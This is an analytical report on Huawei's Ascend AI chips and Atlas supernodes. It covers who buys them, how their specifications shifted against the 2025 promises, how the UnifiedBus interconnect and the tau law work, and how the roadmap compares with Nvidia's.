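Huawei has named the customers' industries but has not published a list of buyers. In 2025, the industries were internet, telecoms and manufacturing, according to CGTN's *Huawei unveils powerful AI computing clusters*. By September 2026, they also included finance, education, healthcare and transport, according to Xinhua.

A buyer's industry roughly indicates who owns it. China's big internet companies are private. Its three main telecoms operators and its largest banks belong to the state, and most of its universities and hospitals are public. Manufacturing and transport include both private and state-owned buyers. The state is therefore the main owner in most of the industries that joined the list after 2025, though Huawei hasn't said how many systems went to each. This affects the comparison with Nvidia, because the government can press state-owned buyers to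 choose Chinese chips. An order from a private internet company is better evidence that the product is good, although export controls limit that company's choice too.

Huawei considers internet companies its most important customers. In a message for 2026 published by 环球网, it called them the main investors in computing infrastructure and promised to adapt its products and organisation to them. Some of the first 20 customers, who averaged 15 systems each, were probably internet companies.

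One Atlas 900 A3 operates in Wuqing, a district of Tianjin, where according to 张's report it supports local companies that train and run models with hundreds of billions of parameters. A single system can therefore serve many organisations. The report does not identify the owner, and it isn't clear whether Huawei would count the owner as one customer or the companies as several.

The speakers at Huawei Connect are weaker evidence. Huawei's conference website (2026) lists executives from three private-sector companies: the speech-recognition specialist iFlytek, the model developer MiniMax and the office-software maker Kingsoft Office. It also lists Guangzhou Pharmaceutical Holdings, owned by the city of Guangzhou, and Nanjing Iron & Steel, controlled by the state-owned group CITIC. iFlytek's chairman spoke about combining its Spark models with Ascend, while MiniMax and Kingsoft Office appeared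 as partners of Huawei Cloud. All five evidently work with Huawei, but the website does not show that any of them bought a supernode, and companies that work through Huawei Cloud may well be renting instead.

Huawei is the only certain user. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a service in which Huawei Cloud runs models on these machines for clients, and the system that Zuo and colleagues tested also came from Huawei Cloud. Huawei has not said whether the 1,000 systems include the supernodes in its own data centres. If they do, Huawei supplied part of the total to itself. If the 370 customers include organisations that rent time on those machines, one supernode can account for dozens of customers, which would help to explain why the number of customers grew much faster than the number of systems.

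## The Atlas 950 supernode and the links between its chips

The 1,000 systems Huawei counts use the Ascend 910C, which was already on sale when Xu set out the roadmap in September 2025. The Ascend 950 is the first chip Huawei had to deliver by a publicly announced date. Xu promised the 950PR, the version for processing prompts and recommendation systems, in the first quarter of 2026. The 950DT, for generating answers and training, was to follow in the fourth quarter, along with the Atlas 950, a supernode of up to 8,192 chips.

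### What arrived, and when

The 950PR came on time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts its mass production in the first quarter of 2026. The chip has as much memory as the 910C (128 GB) but reads it at half the speed. Epoch AI thinks Huawei used something close to the low-power memory found in phones, because China could not yet make enough HBM. Slow memory limits prefill less than decode.

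The 950DT is harder to date because two of Huawei's chairmen gave different accounts on the same day. On September 17, 2026, Wang announced that Ascend 950 supernodes had begun commercial use at scale (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). Xu told the press round table that supernodes with the 950DT were still in testing and that volume supply would start at the end of the year or early in 2027. In Huawei's English summary (2026), he adds that the supply of 950PRs on the market "is not very big".

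Both men can be right if Wang meant supernodes built with the 950PR. Xu's 2025 plan called for that chip in both supernode servers and single cards, and Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists an air-cooled supernode server, the Atlas 850, for the first quarter of 2026. But "at scale" is hard to reconcile with a small supply of chips. Xu's account is safer to rely on because it is more specific and he had no reason to play down a product that his company was promoting that day.

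Some 950DT systems have since begun operating. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post, reports that Huawei and China Telecom's Shanghai branch launched a liquid-cooled cluster in September with room for 1,024 of the chips. Another began running in mid-November in Shantou, on China's southern coast, and handles requests sent by foreign customers over undersea cable. The Shantou project cost 1 billion yuan, or $150 million. At the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT, that would buy at most 7,500 chips, even if none of the money went to the building.

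Huawei Cloud also kept to its timetable for a service built on 1,024-card clusters. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gave the launch dates as September 30 in China and November 30 abroad, and TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that the service opened on both dates. Huawei has therefore met its 2025 promise in the narrow sense that customers could use a 950DT supernode before the end of 2026. In early December, Xu's date for volume supply had not yet arrived.

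### From 8,192 chips to 1,024

Huawei first showed the real machine at Shanghai's AI conference in July. 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, describes a wall-like row of black cabinets containing 1,024 chips. Huawei's product page now lists that number as the maximum. The table compares the page's specifications with Xu's promises. The page gives compute per cabinet, so the figures for one chip and for the whole system are calculated from it.

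| | Promised in September 2025 | On sale in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the largest system | 8,192 | 1,024 |
| Compute cabinets | 128 | 16 |
| FP8 compute per chip | 1 PFLOPS | 0.92 PFLOPS |
| Memory per chip | 144 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory speed per chip | 4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Link bandwidth per chip | 2 TB/s | 1.68 TB/s |
| FP8 compute, whole system | 8 EFLOPS | 0.94 EFLOPS |
| Accelerator memory, whole system | 1,152 TB | 98 TB |

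Some reports still give the higher number, including 陶 (2026), who writes in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* that the machine on show can grow to 8,192 chips. But Xinhua reports that the next supernode, the Ascend 960, raises the maximum from 1,024 cards to 4,096, and 4,096 would be a cut if the 950 already reached 8,192. Most likely the design allows for 8,192 and Huawei sells 1,024. The smaller memory may also be temporary. Epoch AI mentions a "96GB variant" of the 950DT and considers HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production, so a 144 GB version could follow when supply improves.

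After the reduction, the comparison that Xu made in 2025 no longer holds. He said the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's upcoming NVL144, which Nvidia has since renamed and sells as the Rubin version of the NVL72. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster touting 1 FP4 ZettaFLOPS performance* lists the Nvidia system at 1.2 EFLOPS in FP8, so Huawei's sixteen cabinets have about a fifth less computing power than Nvidia's single rack.

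### Why Huawei competes on links

A single 950 is a weak chip by Nvidia's standards. Epoch AI finds that it has about half the FP8 performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300, from the Blackwell generation, delivers 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4, nearly seven times the 950's 2 PFLOPS.

The 950DT is also slower than its predecessor, the 910C, in 16-bit formats. Huawei's product page implies 0.49 PFLOPS per chip, compared with 0.8 for the 910C. Epoch AI attributes the difference to the silicon. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC, while the 950 has two of about 400 and relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, so each wafer yields more usable chips. But the 950DT has hardware for FP8 and FP4, which the 910C lacks, as well as faster memory and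 twice the link bandwidth.

In 2025, Xu promised that the full Atlas 950 would train models 17 times as fast as the Atlas 900 A3. All of that gain was to come from joining more chips together. The Atlas 950 would have 21 times as many chips, so each would train about a fifth more slowly than a 910C, the chip in the A3.

Huawei needs 486 chips to match 72 of Nvidia's B300s in FP4 arithmetic, even if its chips perform as promised. Those chips fill nearly eight cabinets, so data that Nvidia's GPUs exchange inside one rack has to travel between Huawei's cabinets, which is why the links matter so much.

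### How UnifiedBus works

In an ordinary AI cluster, chips within a server or rack exchange data over a bus, which is extremely fast but reaches only about a metre. Data travels between racks over a network, which reaches much further but uses a different protocol for packing and addressing data, so the data has to be repacked at every crossing. According to 母's summary, Liao told the round table that going from NVLink to InfiniBand takes at least a microsecond, while UnifiedBus passes data from the inner network to the outer one in about 150 nanoseconds because both use the same protocol.

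The second difference is how a chip gets data held in another cabinet. In a conventional cluster, one machine prepares and sends the data in a message, and the other receives it and stores it in its own memory. In a supernode with shared memory addressing, every memory location has an address that all the chips can use. A chip issues a load instruction, as it would for its own memory, and the hardware fetches the data. The Atlas 950 has 256 TB of shared address space, more than the 98 TB of memory on its accelerators, so the space can also include ordinary memory attached to its general-purpose processors.

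Third, UnifiedBus connects processors, accelerators, memory, storage and network cards as peers, so any device can start a transfer. In a conventional server, the main processor controls transfers and the accelerators wait for its instructions, which becomes a bottleneck when it must serve thousands of accelerators at once.

Liao (2026), in *Many Processors, Still One Computer*, argues that both chips and switches should have many ports, because the number of chips reachable through a single switch is the product of the two port counts. A chip with 8 ports, each leading to a 64-port switch, can reach about 512 others this way. *UB-Mesh* (2025) describes a data-centre network built on UnifiedBus in which each accelerator has 72 lanes. The network favours direct links between chips, with small switches within a group of racks and large ones between groups. The Atlas 950 uses electrical connections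 inside a cabinet and optical ones between cabinets, because copper cables lose too much signal over distance. The Atlas 960 supernode converts signals to light much closer to the chip.

Huawei's figures for delay apply to different distances. Liao's paper claims a round trip of around 100 nanoseconds. Light travels about 20 metres through glass fibre in that time, so the figure can hold only for chips less than 10 metres apart, even if the switches add no delay. Xu's 2.1 microseconds, from 2025, is a better guide for a whole supernode, whose cables can run more than 200 metres. Tao (陶) gives 3 microseconds for a round trip on the machine shown in July.

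Liao also writes that communication has become roughly 500 times faster, but he is comparing it with TCP/IP, the ordinary protocol of the internet. AI clusters mostly avoid TCP/IP for this kind of traffic and use RDMA, which lets one machine write into another's memory with little software in between. Xu put the best existing delay between chips in different cabinets at about 3 microseconds, so his figure of 2.1 microseconds was a 30% improvement. That is far less than 500-fold, but it is useful in a machine that has to wait for its slowest message thousands of times a second.

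Huawei published the specification in 2025 so other companies could build for it. Xu says most downloads have come from Silicon Valley, which is a sign of curiosity more than adoption.

### Peerium and nested supersteps

In September 2026, Huawei gave the whole design a name, Peerium, and presented the Atlas 950 as its first product. Liao's paper supplies the theory. It starts from bulk synchronous parallelism, or BSP, a model that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1990 for programming many processors at once. A BSP program runs in "supersteps". Every processor works on its own data, then they exchange results, and then all of them wait at a barrier until the exchange is complete. The time for one superstep is

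slowest processor's work + data exchanged ÷ network speed + time for the barrier.

The time a barrier takes limits how finely engineers can divide the work. Liao gives just under 10 microseconds for a barrier across a supernode of more than 8,000 nodes. Chips that stop after every 10 microseconds of work would therefore spend about half their time at the barrier, compared with about a thousandth if they stop after every 10 milliseconds.

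In a real cluster, two chips on the same board can exchange data far faster than two in different halls. Valiant's model leaves out this difference, assuming one network speed and one barrier for the whole machine, so Liao nests the model. A superstep for the whole machine contains smaller supersteps within each supernode, which contain still smaller ones within each cabinet, and so on down to the chip. Each level has its own barrier, and only the chips at that level wait for it.

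Training a large model suits this well because engineers already divide the work in several ways at once. Liao lists six of these ways, and the table shows four.

| Kind of parallelism | What each chip or group handles | How often they exchange results | What this requires of the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Part of a single matrix multiplication | Many times in every layer | Very short delays |
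| Expert | Some of the model's experts | Whenever tokens go to an expert and come back | High bandwidth between all chips at once |
| Pipeline | Some of the model's layers | When one group hands its results to the next | Little; it works between racks |
| Data | Its own share of the training text | Once per update of the parameters | Least of all; it can span halls |

Frequent exchanges belong on the short, fast links and rare ones on the long links. Engineers who train on Nvidia hardware also do this, usually with tensor parallelism inside the rack and data parallelism across racks. Liao acknowledges that this structure already exists and that people now maintain it by hand in configuration files. He adds a single description of both the program and the machine, along with hardware whose speed drops less abruptly from one level to the next.

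Some problems, such as tracing connections through a large social network, don't divide this way because any part may require data from any other. Liao advises keeping such work inside one supernode.

Huawei announced in its press release that Peerium "breaks through the Turing paradigm", but in the paper Liao calls his design "a continuation of von Neumann's idea, not a break from it". The paper is an argument about design and reports no training run. Liao cites Huawei's own UnifiedBus website for the figures on delay and bandwidth per chip.

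### Xu's comparison with Nvidia

Xu told the round table that bandwidth in Nvidia's latest NVL72 is 1.8 TB/s inside the rack and 0.2 TB/s outside it, while UnifiedBus provides up to 0.8 TB/s between cabinets. The Nvidia figures are correct for the Blackwell Ultra version. Each GPU has 1.8 TB/s over NVLink. *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models*, a set of slides by Tan (2025), who works for Huawei, includes the same number. Each GPU's network card carries 800 gigabits per second each way, or 0.2 TB/s in both directions combined.

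Those figures were nearly out of date when he gave them. For the Rubin version, which had shipped by November, Nvidia specifies 3.6 TB/s per GPU inside the rack, more than twice Huawei's 1.68 TB/s, and 0.4 TB/s outside. Nvidia's bandwidth still drops to a ninth outside the rack, but Huawei's advantage there shrinks from four times Nvidia's bandwidth to twice.

Huawei's bandwidth also falls by about half between cabinets, but it is still an advantage for a model too large for one rack. The advantage is even greater relative to chip speed, because Huawei's slower chips need less data each second to stay busy. For each FP8 operation it can perform, a 950DT has about 20 times as much bandwidth between cabinets as a Blackwell GPU. Huawei uses up part of this surplus by splitting the model over several times as many chips, which then have to exchange more data.

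### What higher utilisation is worth

Huawei's main evidence that the links help is a higher MFU, the share of peak compute that does useful work. According to 李, Yang Chaobin, who heads Huawei's telecoms and computing business, told the conference that UnifiedBus raises MFU from 20% to 35% in a cluster of 100,000 cards.

At 1 PFLOPS each, 100,000 chips have a peak of 100 EFLOPS. An MFU of 20% leaves 20 EFLOPS of useful work, and 35% leaves 35. A training run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, about what a trillion-parameter model needs, would take 35 days at 20% and 20 days at 35%. Finishing in 20 days at an MFU of 20% would require another 75,000 chips. For a company that cannot get enough chips made, raising MFU from 20% to 35% would help more than almost any improvement to the chip itself.

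The gain is 1.75-fold, which doesn't match Huawei's other figure of 2.75-fold, taken from a simulation. Xu said at the round table that tests had verified a large rise in MFU, but he gave no details of the tests. Since 950DT supernodes were still in testing at the time, the 35% is probably a projection from smaller systems.

Results from older Ascend chips suggest that 35% is ambitious but plausible. CTyun, China Telecom's cloud company, reports 44% for training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 1,152 Ascend 910B cards. Huawei's engineers reached 30% on about 6,000 Ascend chips with a mixture-of-experts model, which is harder to train efficiently. Huawei now expects to exceed that 30% with more than 16 times as many chips.

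MFU is also a poor guide to the relative speed of different chips. A 950 running at 35% MFU does 0.35 PFLOPS of useful work, while an H100, which has twice the peak, does 0.4 PFLOPS at 20%.

### The costs in power and failures

Each cabinet of the Atlas 950 holds 64 chips and uses about 100 kilowatts, according to Huawei's product page, so the full system of sixteen cabinets needs about 1.6 megawatts. It delivers about 0.6 PFLOPS of FP8 compute per kilowatt, compared with about 2.8 for the Blackwell NVL72 that Nvidia sold in 2025. Huawei's system therefore uses nearly five times as much electricity per operation. The gap was narrower for the 910C supernode. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) put it at 2.6 times in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, though their firm, SemiAnalysis, has also given a figure of 2.3. The increase in the gap may be overstated if 100 kilowatts is the most a cabinet can draw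 rather than what it normally uses.

The links use some of that power. Patel and colleagues counted 14 optical transceivers per chip in the 910C supernode. Each transceiver converts electrical signals into light and back, and any of them can fail.

Failures become the harder problem as a cluster grows. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 GPUs, unplanned interruptions stopped the run 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. 陶 presents this as the limit of conventional networks. But Meta traced more than half of the interruptions to the GPUs and their memory, and better links would not have prevented those.

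Huawei's protections against failure deal mainly with the links. Xu said in 2025 that the system finds a fault on an optical path and switches to another path within about 100 nanoseconds, too quickly for the program to detect. The product page lists spare optical paths, automatic retransmission and links that keep working when some of their lanes fail. For other breakdowns, Huawei Cloud says its service can restore training within 10 minutes and keep a run going for 40 days.

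That is good enough for a single supernode. At Meta's failure rate, 1,024 chips would suffer one interruption every two days. If each interruption stopped the whole machine for 10 minutes, 40 days of training would lose little more than three hours. With 256,000 chips, interruptions would come about every 12 minutes, and the same 10-minute stops would leave little time for training. A cluster of that size needs chips that fail much less often, or software that can replace a failed part while the rest keeps running.

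### The cluster of 256,000 cards

Huawei says it is building such a cluster. Its September 17 press release describes it as "already being deployed", and Xu told reporters the same day that it was being deployed and tested. Liao's paper also describes a system of this class as under deployment. Huawei did not name a site, an owner or a completion date in any of the three.

The cluster's 256,000 cards are close to the number that one site can power. Liao said at the round table that China's frontier laboratories will want to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, which requires a machine of roughly this size. Liao added that about 200,000 cards is a fairly conservative estimate of how many a single campus can get the electricity to run. At the cabinet's rated power, 256,000 cards need 400 megawatts before cooling. A Huawei slide gives 3,500 megawatts for a million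 cards of an unspecified type, which would mean about 900 megawatts for this cluster.

The cluster is one computer only in a loose sense, although Liao describes it as one, "not a network of two hundred thousand machines glued together". A supernode holds at most 1,024 cards, so the cluster has at least 250 supernodes. Its accelerators would have about 25,000 TB of memory, nearly a hundred times the 256 TB that an Atlas 950 can address as one space. The supernodes share a protocol and a plan for dividing the work, but on these specifications a chip cannot read all the cluster's memory as if it were its own.

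A cluster of Huawei's 256,000 cards would be one of the world's larger training machines. Live Science's *Huawei unveils 'SuperCluster' architecture designed to make 1 million AI chips work* compares Huawei's plans with Colossus, the 200,000-chip cluster that Elon Musk's AI company uses. Since a 950 has about half the performance of an H100, Huawei's 256,000 cards equal around 120,000 H100s. They would also make up about half of the Atlas 950 SuperCluster that Huawei announced in 2025, which Tom's Hardware lists at 524 EFLOPS in FP8.

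How soon Huawei can fill the cluster depends on how many 950DTs it can make. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 320,000, and the cluster would take four-fifths of them. ServerNews, citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the same chips in Inner Mongolia. If these are separate projects and Epoch AI's estimate is about right, Huawei won't make enough 950DTs in 2026 to complete both.

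## A new Ascend chip every year, each with double the compute

Huawei cannot make enough 950s, so it has a lot to gain from a faster successor. In his 2025 keynote, Xu promised "a 1-year release cycle and double compute with each release". In September 2026, Wang brought part of that schedule forward and added the Ascend 980 for 2029.

### The roadmaps of 2025 and 2026

The table combines Xu's roadmap with the new dates in Huawei's press text, which 财经网 published. Compute is in PFLOPS. Where Huawei gave only a multiple, the table shows the figure calculated from it. The 950PR's memory figures come from Epoch AI.

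| Chip | Date given in 2025 | Date given in 2026 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory speed | Link bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | On sale | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | Volume supply around the new year | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
| 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | 2 | 4 or 8 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
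| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 4 | 8 | Not given | At least 12 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| 980 | Not yet announced | 2029 | 8 | 16 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

In 2025 Huawei planned the 960 as a single chip. It has since split it into two versions, as it did the 950, but will release them in the reverse order. The 950PR came first because it could do without HBM, which was scarce. The first 960 will be the version that needs fast memory, so Huawei apparently expects to have more HBM by then. According to 母's summary of the press round table, Xu said there would have been no progress on the 960 without progress in HBM.

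The 960PR has two possible FP4 figures because the reports conflict. Xu told the round table that only the 960's schedule had changed and that its specifications were still those he gave in 2025, which means 4 PFLOPS. But Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*, an article for Tom's Hardware, that the 960PR's FP4 performance "doubles expectations", which would make it 8 PFLOPS. Both can be right if Xu was thinking of the 960DT. Extra low-precision arithmetic suits a chip for processing prompts, and Nvidia similarly raised the FP4 speed of its B300 by half while leaving its FP8 speed unchanged.

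### When customers can buy a 960

Wang said the 960DT would be "ready" in the first quarter of 2027, but did not explain what that means. Wang also said the air-cooled supernode would go on sale in the second quarter and the liquid-cooled one in the third. Xu had promised the large Atlas 960 supernode for the fourth quarter, so although the chip is three quarters early, a laboratory waiting to train on the large supernode would get it only one quarter early.

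That difference is easy to miss. Cooter (2026), in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, writes that Huawei plans to "release" the 960DT in the first quarter. The industry analyst Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, finds Huawei's change to its own deadlines more interesting than the chip launch, but warns that some of the numbers "still need a datasheet".

The new dates also space the yearly chips unevenly. Volume supply of the 950DT may not start until early 2027, just as Huawei finishes its replacement, the 960DT. The 970 will follow seven quarters later if Huawei keeps to the fourth quarter of 2028, but Wang gave only the year.

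### Does the compute really double?

From the 950 onwards, Huawei plans to double compute with each chip, from 1 PFLOPS in FP8 to 2, 4 and then 8. Compute did not double from the 910C to the 950 in any format that both chips support. In 16-bit formats, it fell from 0.8 PFLOPS to about 0.5. The 910C also reaches about 1.5 PFLOPS with 8-bit integers, while the 950 reaches 1 in FP8. The 950 doubles the 910C's performance only when its FP4 figure is compared with the older chip's figure in a longer format. By Epoch AI's conversion method, the 910C is equivalent to 0.8 of an Nvidia H100 and the 950 to 0.5.

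The doublings therefore start from a low point. Measured from the 910C in 2025, 8-bit compute would grow about fivefold by 2029. That is roughly 50% a year, which is still fast but half the advertised rate.

Memory improves less evenly than compute. The 950DT that Huawei sells has 96 GB, less than the 910C's 128, and reads it only a quarter faster. The 960 would have 288 GB and read it twice as fast as the 950DT. For the 970, Xu promised an increase in memory speed of "at least 1.5 times", although he said in the same speech that every new chip would double it. Epoch AI's figure for the 970 is 14.4 TB/s, which would be nearly double the 960's speed.

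Link bandwidth grows least in the next generation, the 960. Xu said the 960 would have twice as many ports as the 950, but he also gave a total bandwidth of 34 PB/s for 15,488 chips, or about 2.2 TB/s each. That is 10% more than the 950 for twice the compute, so bandwidth per operation falls by almost half. This matters more to Huawei than to Nvidia because Huawei relies on links to make up for weak chips. The 970 is due to double both compute and link bandwidth, which would keep bandwidth per operation at the 960's level.

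Epoch AI expects Huawei to get most of the extra compute by putting more silicon in each package. The 950 and 960 use the same manufacturing process, and the 970 will probably use one that fits only about 20% more transistors into the same area. The 950 has roughly 800 square millimetres of computing silicon. Without improvements in design or clock speed, a 970 with four times the 950's compute would need about 2,700 square millimetres, equal to nearly seven dies of the size used in the 950. A single die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so Huawei must join several in one package, where one bad connection can ruin all of them.

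If Huawei doubles a chip's speed by doubling its silicon, it can make only about half as many chips from the same number of wafers, so the total compute it ships hardly changes. Customers still benefit, because they have fewer packages to connect.

### From 15,488 chips to 4,096

Huawei has shrunk the supernode it planned around the 960. Its English press release, reprinted by newswit as *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), calls the new version the Atlas 960E.

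| | Atlas 960, as planned in 2025 | Atlas 960E, as announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 15,488 | 4,096 |
| FP8 compute | 30 EFLOPS | 8 EFLOPS |
| FP4 compute | 60 EFLOPS | 16 EFLOPS |
| HBM | 4,460 TB | About 1,000 TB |
| On sale | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 |

Xu had promised that the Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips, would deliver eight EFLOPS by the end of 2026. Huawei now plans to deliver that much compute three quarters later, with half as many chips. The new machine would still be about eight times as powerful as the 1,024-chip Atlas 950 that Huawei actually sells.

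Some reports still use the old figure of 15,488 chips. *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (Jin, 2026) describes a machine of that size, in 220 racks, as new in September 2026, but also says Huawei's optics can join up to 4,000 processors in one supernode. The first figure probably comes from the 2025 plan. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) also describes clusters of 15,488 chips, with 120 EFLOPS, which fits its higher FP4 figure for the 960PR. The "E" in the new name leaves room for a larger Atlas 960 later, but Huawei has given no date for one.

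Huawei also hasn't explained the smaller size. Its press text comes closest with a simulation of 100,000-card clusters, in which supernodes of about 4,000 cards achieved 2.75 times the MFU of ordinary eight-card servers. This supports building large supernodes but doesn't show that 4,096 cards are better than 15,488. The gain is also hard to reconcile with Huawei's explanation that communication takes more than 40% of training time in conventional clusters. Removing 40% of the time would make training about 1.7 times as fast. For faster communication alone to make it 2.75 times as fast, communication would have to take at least 64% of the time.

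Memory may be a better explanation. Huawei is marketing the system for models with ten trillion parameters. Common training methods store about 16 bytes per parameter, including the corrections and running averages used to adjust each one, so a model that size needs about 160 TB. A supernode with 1,000 TB can easily hold that and the intermediate results. Adding another 11,000 chips would require longer cables, cause more frequent failures and use scarce chips that could go to other customers. Customers who need more can connect supernodes into a cluster of up to 512,000 cards, or a million with a more complex network.

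### Optics five centimetres from the chip

The Atlas 960E will also be the first supernode with near-packaged optics, or NPO. In most clusters, the transceivers that convert electrical signals into light are pluggable modules at the edge of the circuit board. The signal weakens so much as it crosses the board in copper that the module needs electronics that use a lot of power to restore it. With NPO, the converter sits on the board close to the chip. In Huawei's version, called Hi-ONE, the signal travels through about 5 centimetres of copper.

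Another approach, co-packaged optics (CPO), puts the converter inside the chip's own package and shortens the copper to about 5 millimetres. Nvidia uses it in some network switches. Xu told the round table that NPO costs nearly 40% less, and that the owner doesn't have to throw away the AI chip when a converter breaks. The second advantage matters a lot to Huawei, which is short of chips.

Huawei says 5,500 Hi-ONE units replace 48,000 ordinary modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. The total capacity is about the same, since each Hi-ONE carries 7.2 terabits per second and each ordinary module carries 0.8. But if an Ascend 960 uses at least as much power as a 950, the whole system needs at least 6.4 megawatts, so the saving is less than a tenth of the total. Huawei uses nearly five times as much electricity per operation as Nvidia, and the saving does little to close that gap.

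Fewer parts should also mean fewer failures. Huawei says the system will run twice as long between faults and be available 99.8% of the time. A cluster of 100,000 cards needs about 25 of these supernodes. If they fail independently, all 25 will be available at once about 95% of the time.

Hi-ONE is unusual in having a built-in light source. Liao said most manufacturers feed 32 signals from one external laser, which must then be 32 times as powerful and causes problems at the connections. A built-in source avoids this but has to work near a hot processor, and Liao acknowledged that even small temperature changes can stop optical components working properly. He expected mass production to begin soon, but Huawei already describes Hi-ONE in the press text as the industry's first mass-produced NPO product.

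### He Tingbo's tau law

For the 970 and 980, Wang said Huawei would rely on the tau law, which the company announced in May 2026 as a replacement for Moore's law (Huawei, 2026). Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, mainly because manufacturers make them smaller. Huawei cannot keep shrinking transistors without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which export controls keep out of China. Under the tau law, engineers should instead shorten the time that signals take (τ) at every level from the transistor to the whole supernode. *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law* (Cao, 2026) reports that Huawei's founder, Ren, regards the law as crucial for survival.

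The tau law is more a design programme than a law, because Huawei does not say how fast τ should fall. Huawei does make one forecast that outsiders can check, which is that its best chips will match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

The main technique is LogicFolding, in which engineers spread a circuit over two layers of silicon and bond the layers with tiny copper contacts. Signals that used to travel hundreds of micrometres sideways can then go straight through to the other layer. Shorter wires reduce delay, which depends on a wire's resistance multiplied by its capacitance (the charge it takes to change its voltage). Both grow with length, so a wire half as long has a quarter of the delay.

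*Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) reports measurements from the first folded chip, the Kirin 2026 for phones. It has 55% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor, though that counts both layers over the same area. Its small AI processor does the same work with 66% less power. The paper argues that critics who expected stacked circuits to overheat overlooked how much energy a chip uses to move signals along wires.

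Her own figures suggest that shorter wires explain only part of the saving. The power a circuit uses while working is roughly

share of circuit switching × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency.

In the folded AI processor, the clock runs 63% slower and the voltage falls from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. Those changes alone would cut power by about 85%. The actual saving was 66%, which implies that the circuit switches about twice as much capacitance as before. It does so because Huawei used the extra transistors to build four large cores in place of one large and two small ones. Most of the saving therefore comes from running more hardware at a lower speed and voltage, and He Tingbo acknowledges that voltage contributed more than wiring. Folding let Huawei fit that hardware into a phone.

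Folding is less useful in a data centre, where Huawei is short of silicon rather than floor space. It saves area but not silicon, since the second layer also has to come from a wafer. Data-centre chips also spend much of their time at full speed, where the folded processor was 2.4 times as fast as its predecessor but produced more heat per square millimetre. She acknowledges this, calling τ a law of time and not of energy.

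### Can design make up for older manufacturing?

Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, a commentary for TechInsights, finds little new in the tau law. He argues that Huawei has "simply rebranded advanced packaging as LogicFolding", and that similar ideas have made little progress for five decades because of cost and heat. The Kirin results reasonably answer the objection about heat for a phone chip, which uses perhaps 10 watts, but they are much weaker evidence for an Ascend, which uses hundreds.

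Cost is the harder problem. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone-sized dies have no fatal defect, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies will have none. A stack needs two good dies, so about half the phone stacks would work but only around 1% of the large ones, even before bonding failures. Huawei could limit the losses by using smaller dies or building in spare circuits, but the low yield of large stacks explains why it is starting with phones.

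Designing folded circuits also requires new software, a market that American companies dominate. *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers have embraced the tau law, but analysts warn that they will find it hard to break the Americans' hold. Hutcheson, however, thinks China's design-software industry could become a major disruptive force.

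None of this will help the chips on the current roadmap much, because Epoch AI expects the first folded Ascend in 2030, a year after the 980. So when Wang credits the tau law for the 970 and 980, he must mean its other parts, such as better links and chip architecture. These can raise the share of peak compute that customers use, but the doubled peak has to come mostly from more silicon. If Huawei does reach the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031, Epoch AI expects its chips to use more power and cost more than chips actually made on that process.

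### Against Nvidia's roadmap

Nvidia is also trying to release new hardware every year. The table compares peak FP4 compute per chip. The figures for Rubin and Rubin Ultra are based on Epoch AI's estimates, and the range for Rubin Ultra is wide because Nvidia may still change its design.

| Year | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 950: 2 PFLOPS | Rubin: about 35 PFLOPS | 17 times |
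| 2027 | 960: 4 PFLOPS | Rubin or Rubin Ultra: 35 to 70 PFLOPS | 9 to 18 times |
| 2028 | 970: 8 PFLOPS | Rubin Ultra: 35 to 70 PFLOPS; Feynman: unknown | At least 4 to 9 times |
| 2029 | 980: 16 PFLOPS | Feynman: unknown | Unknown |

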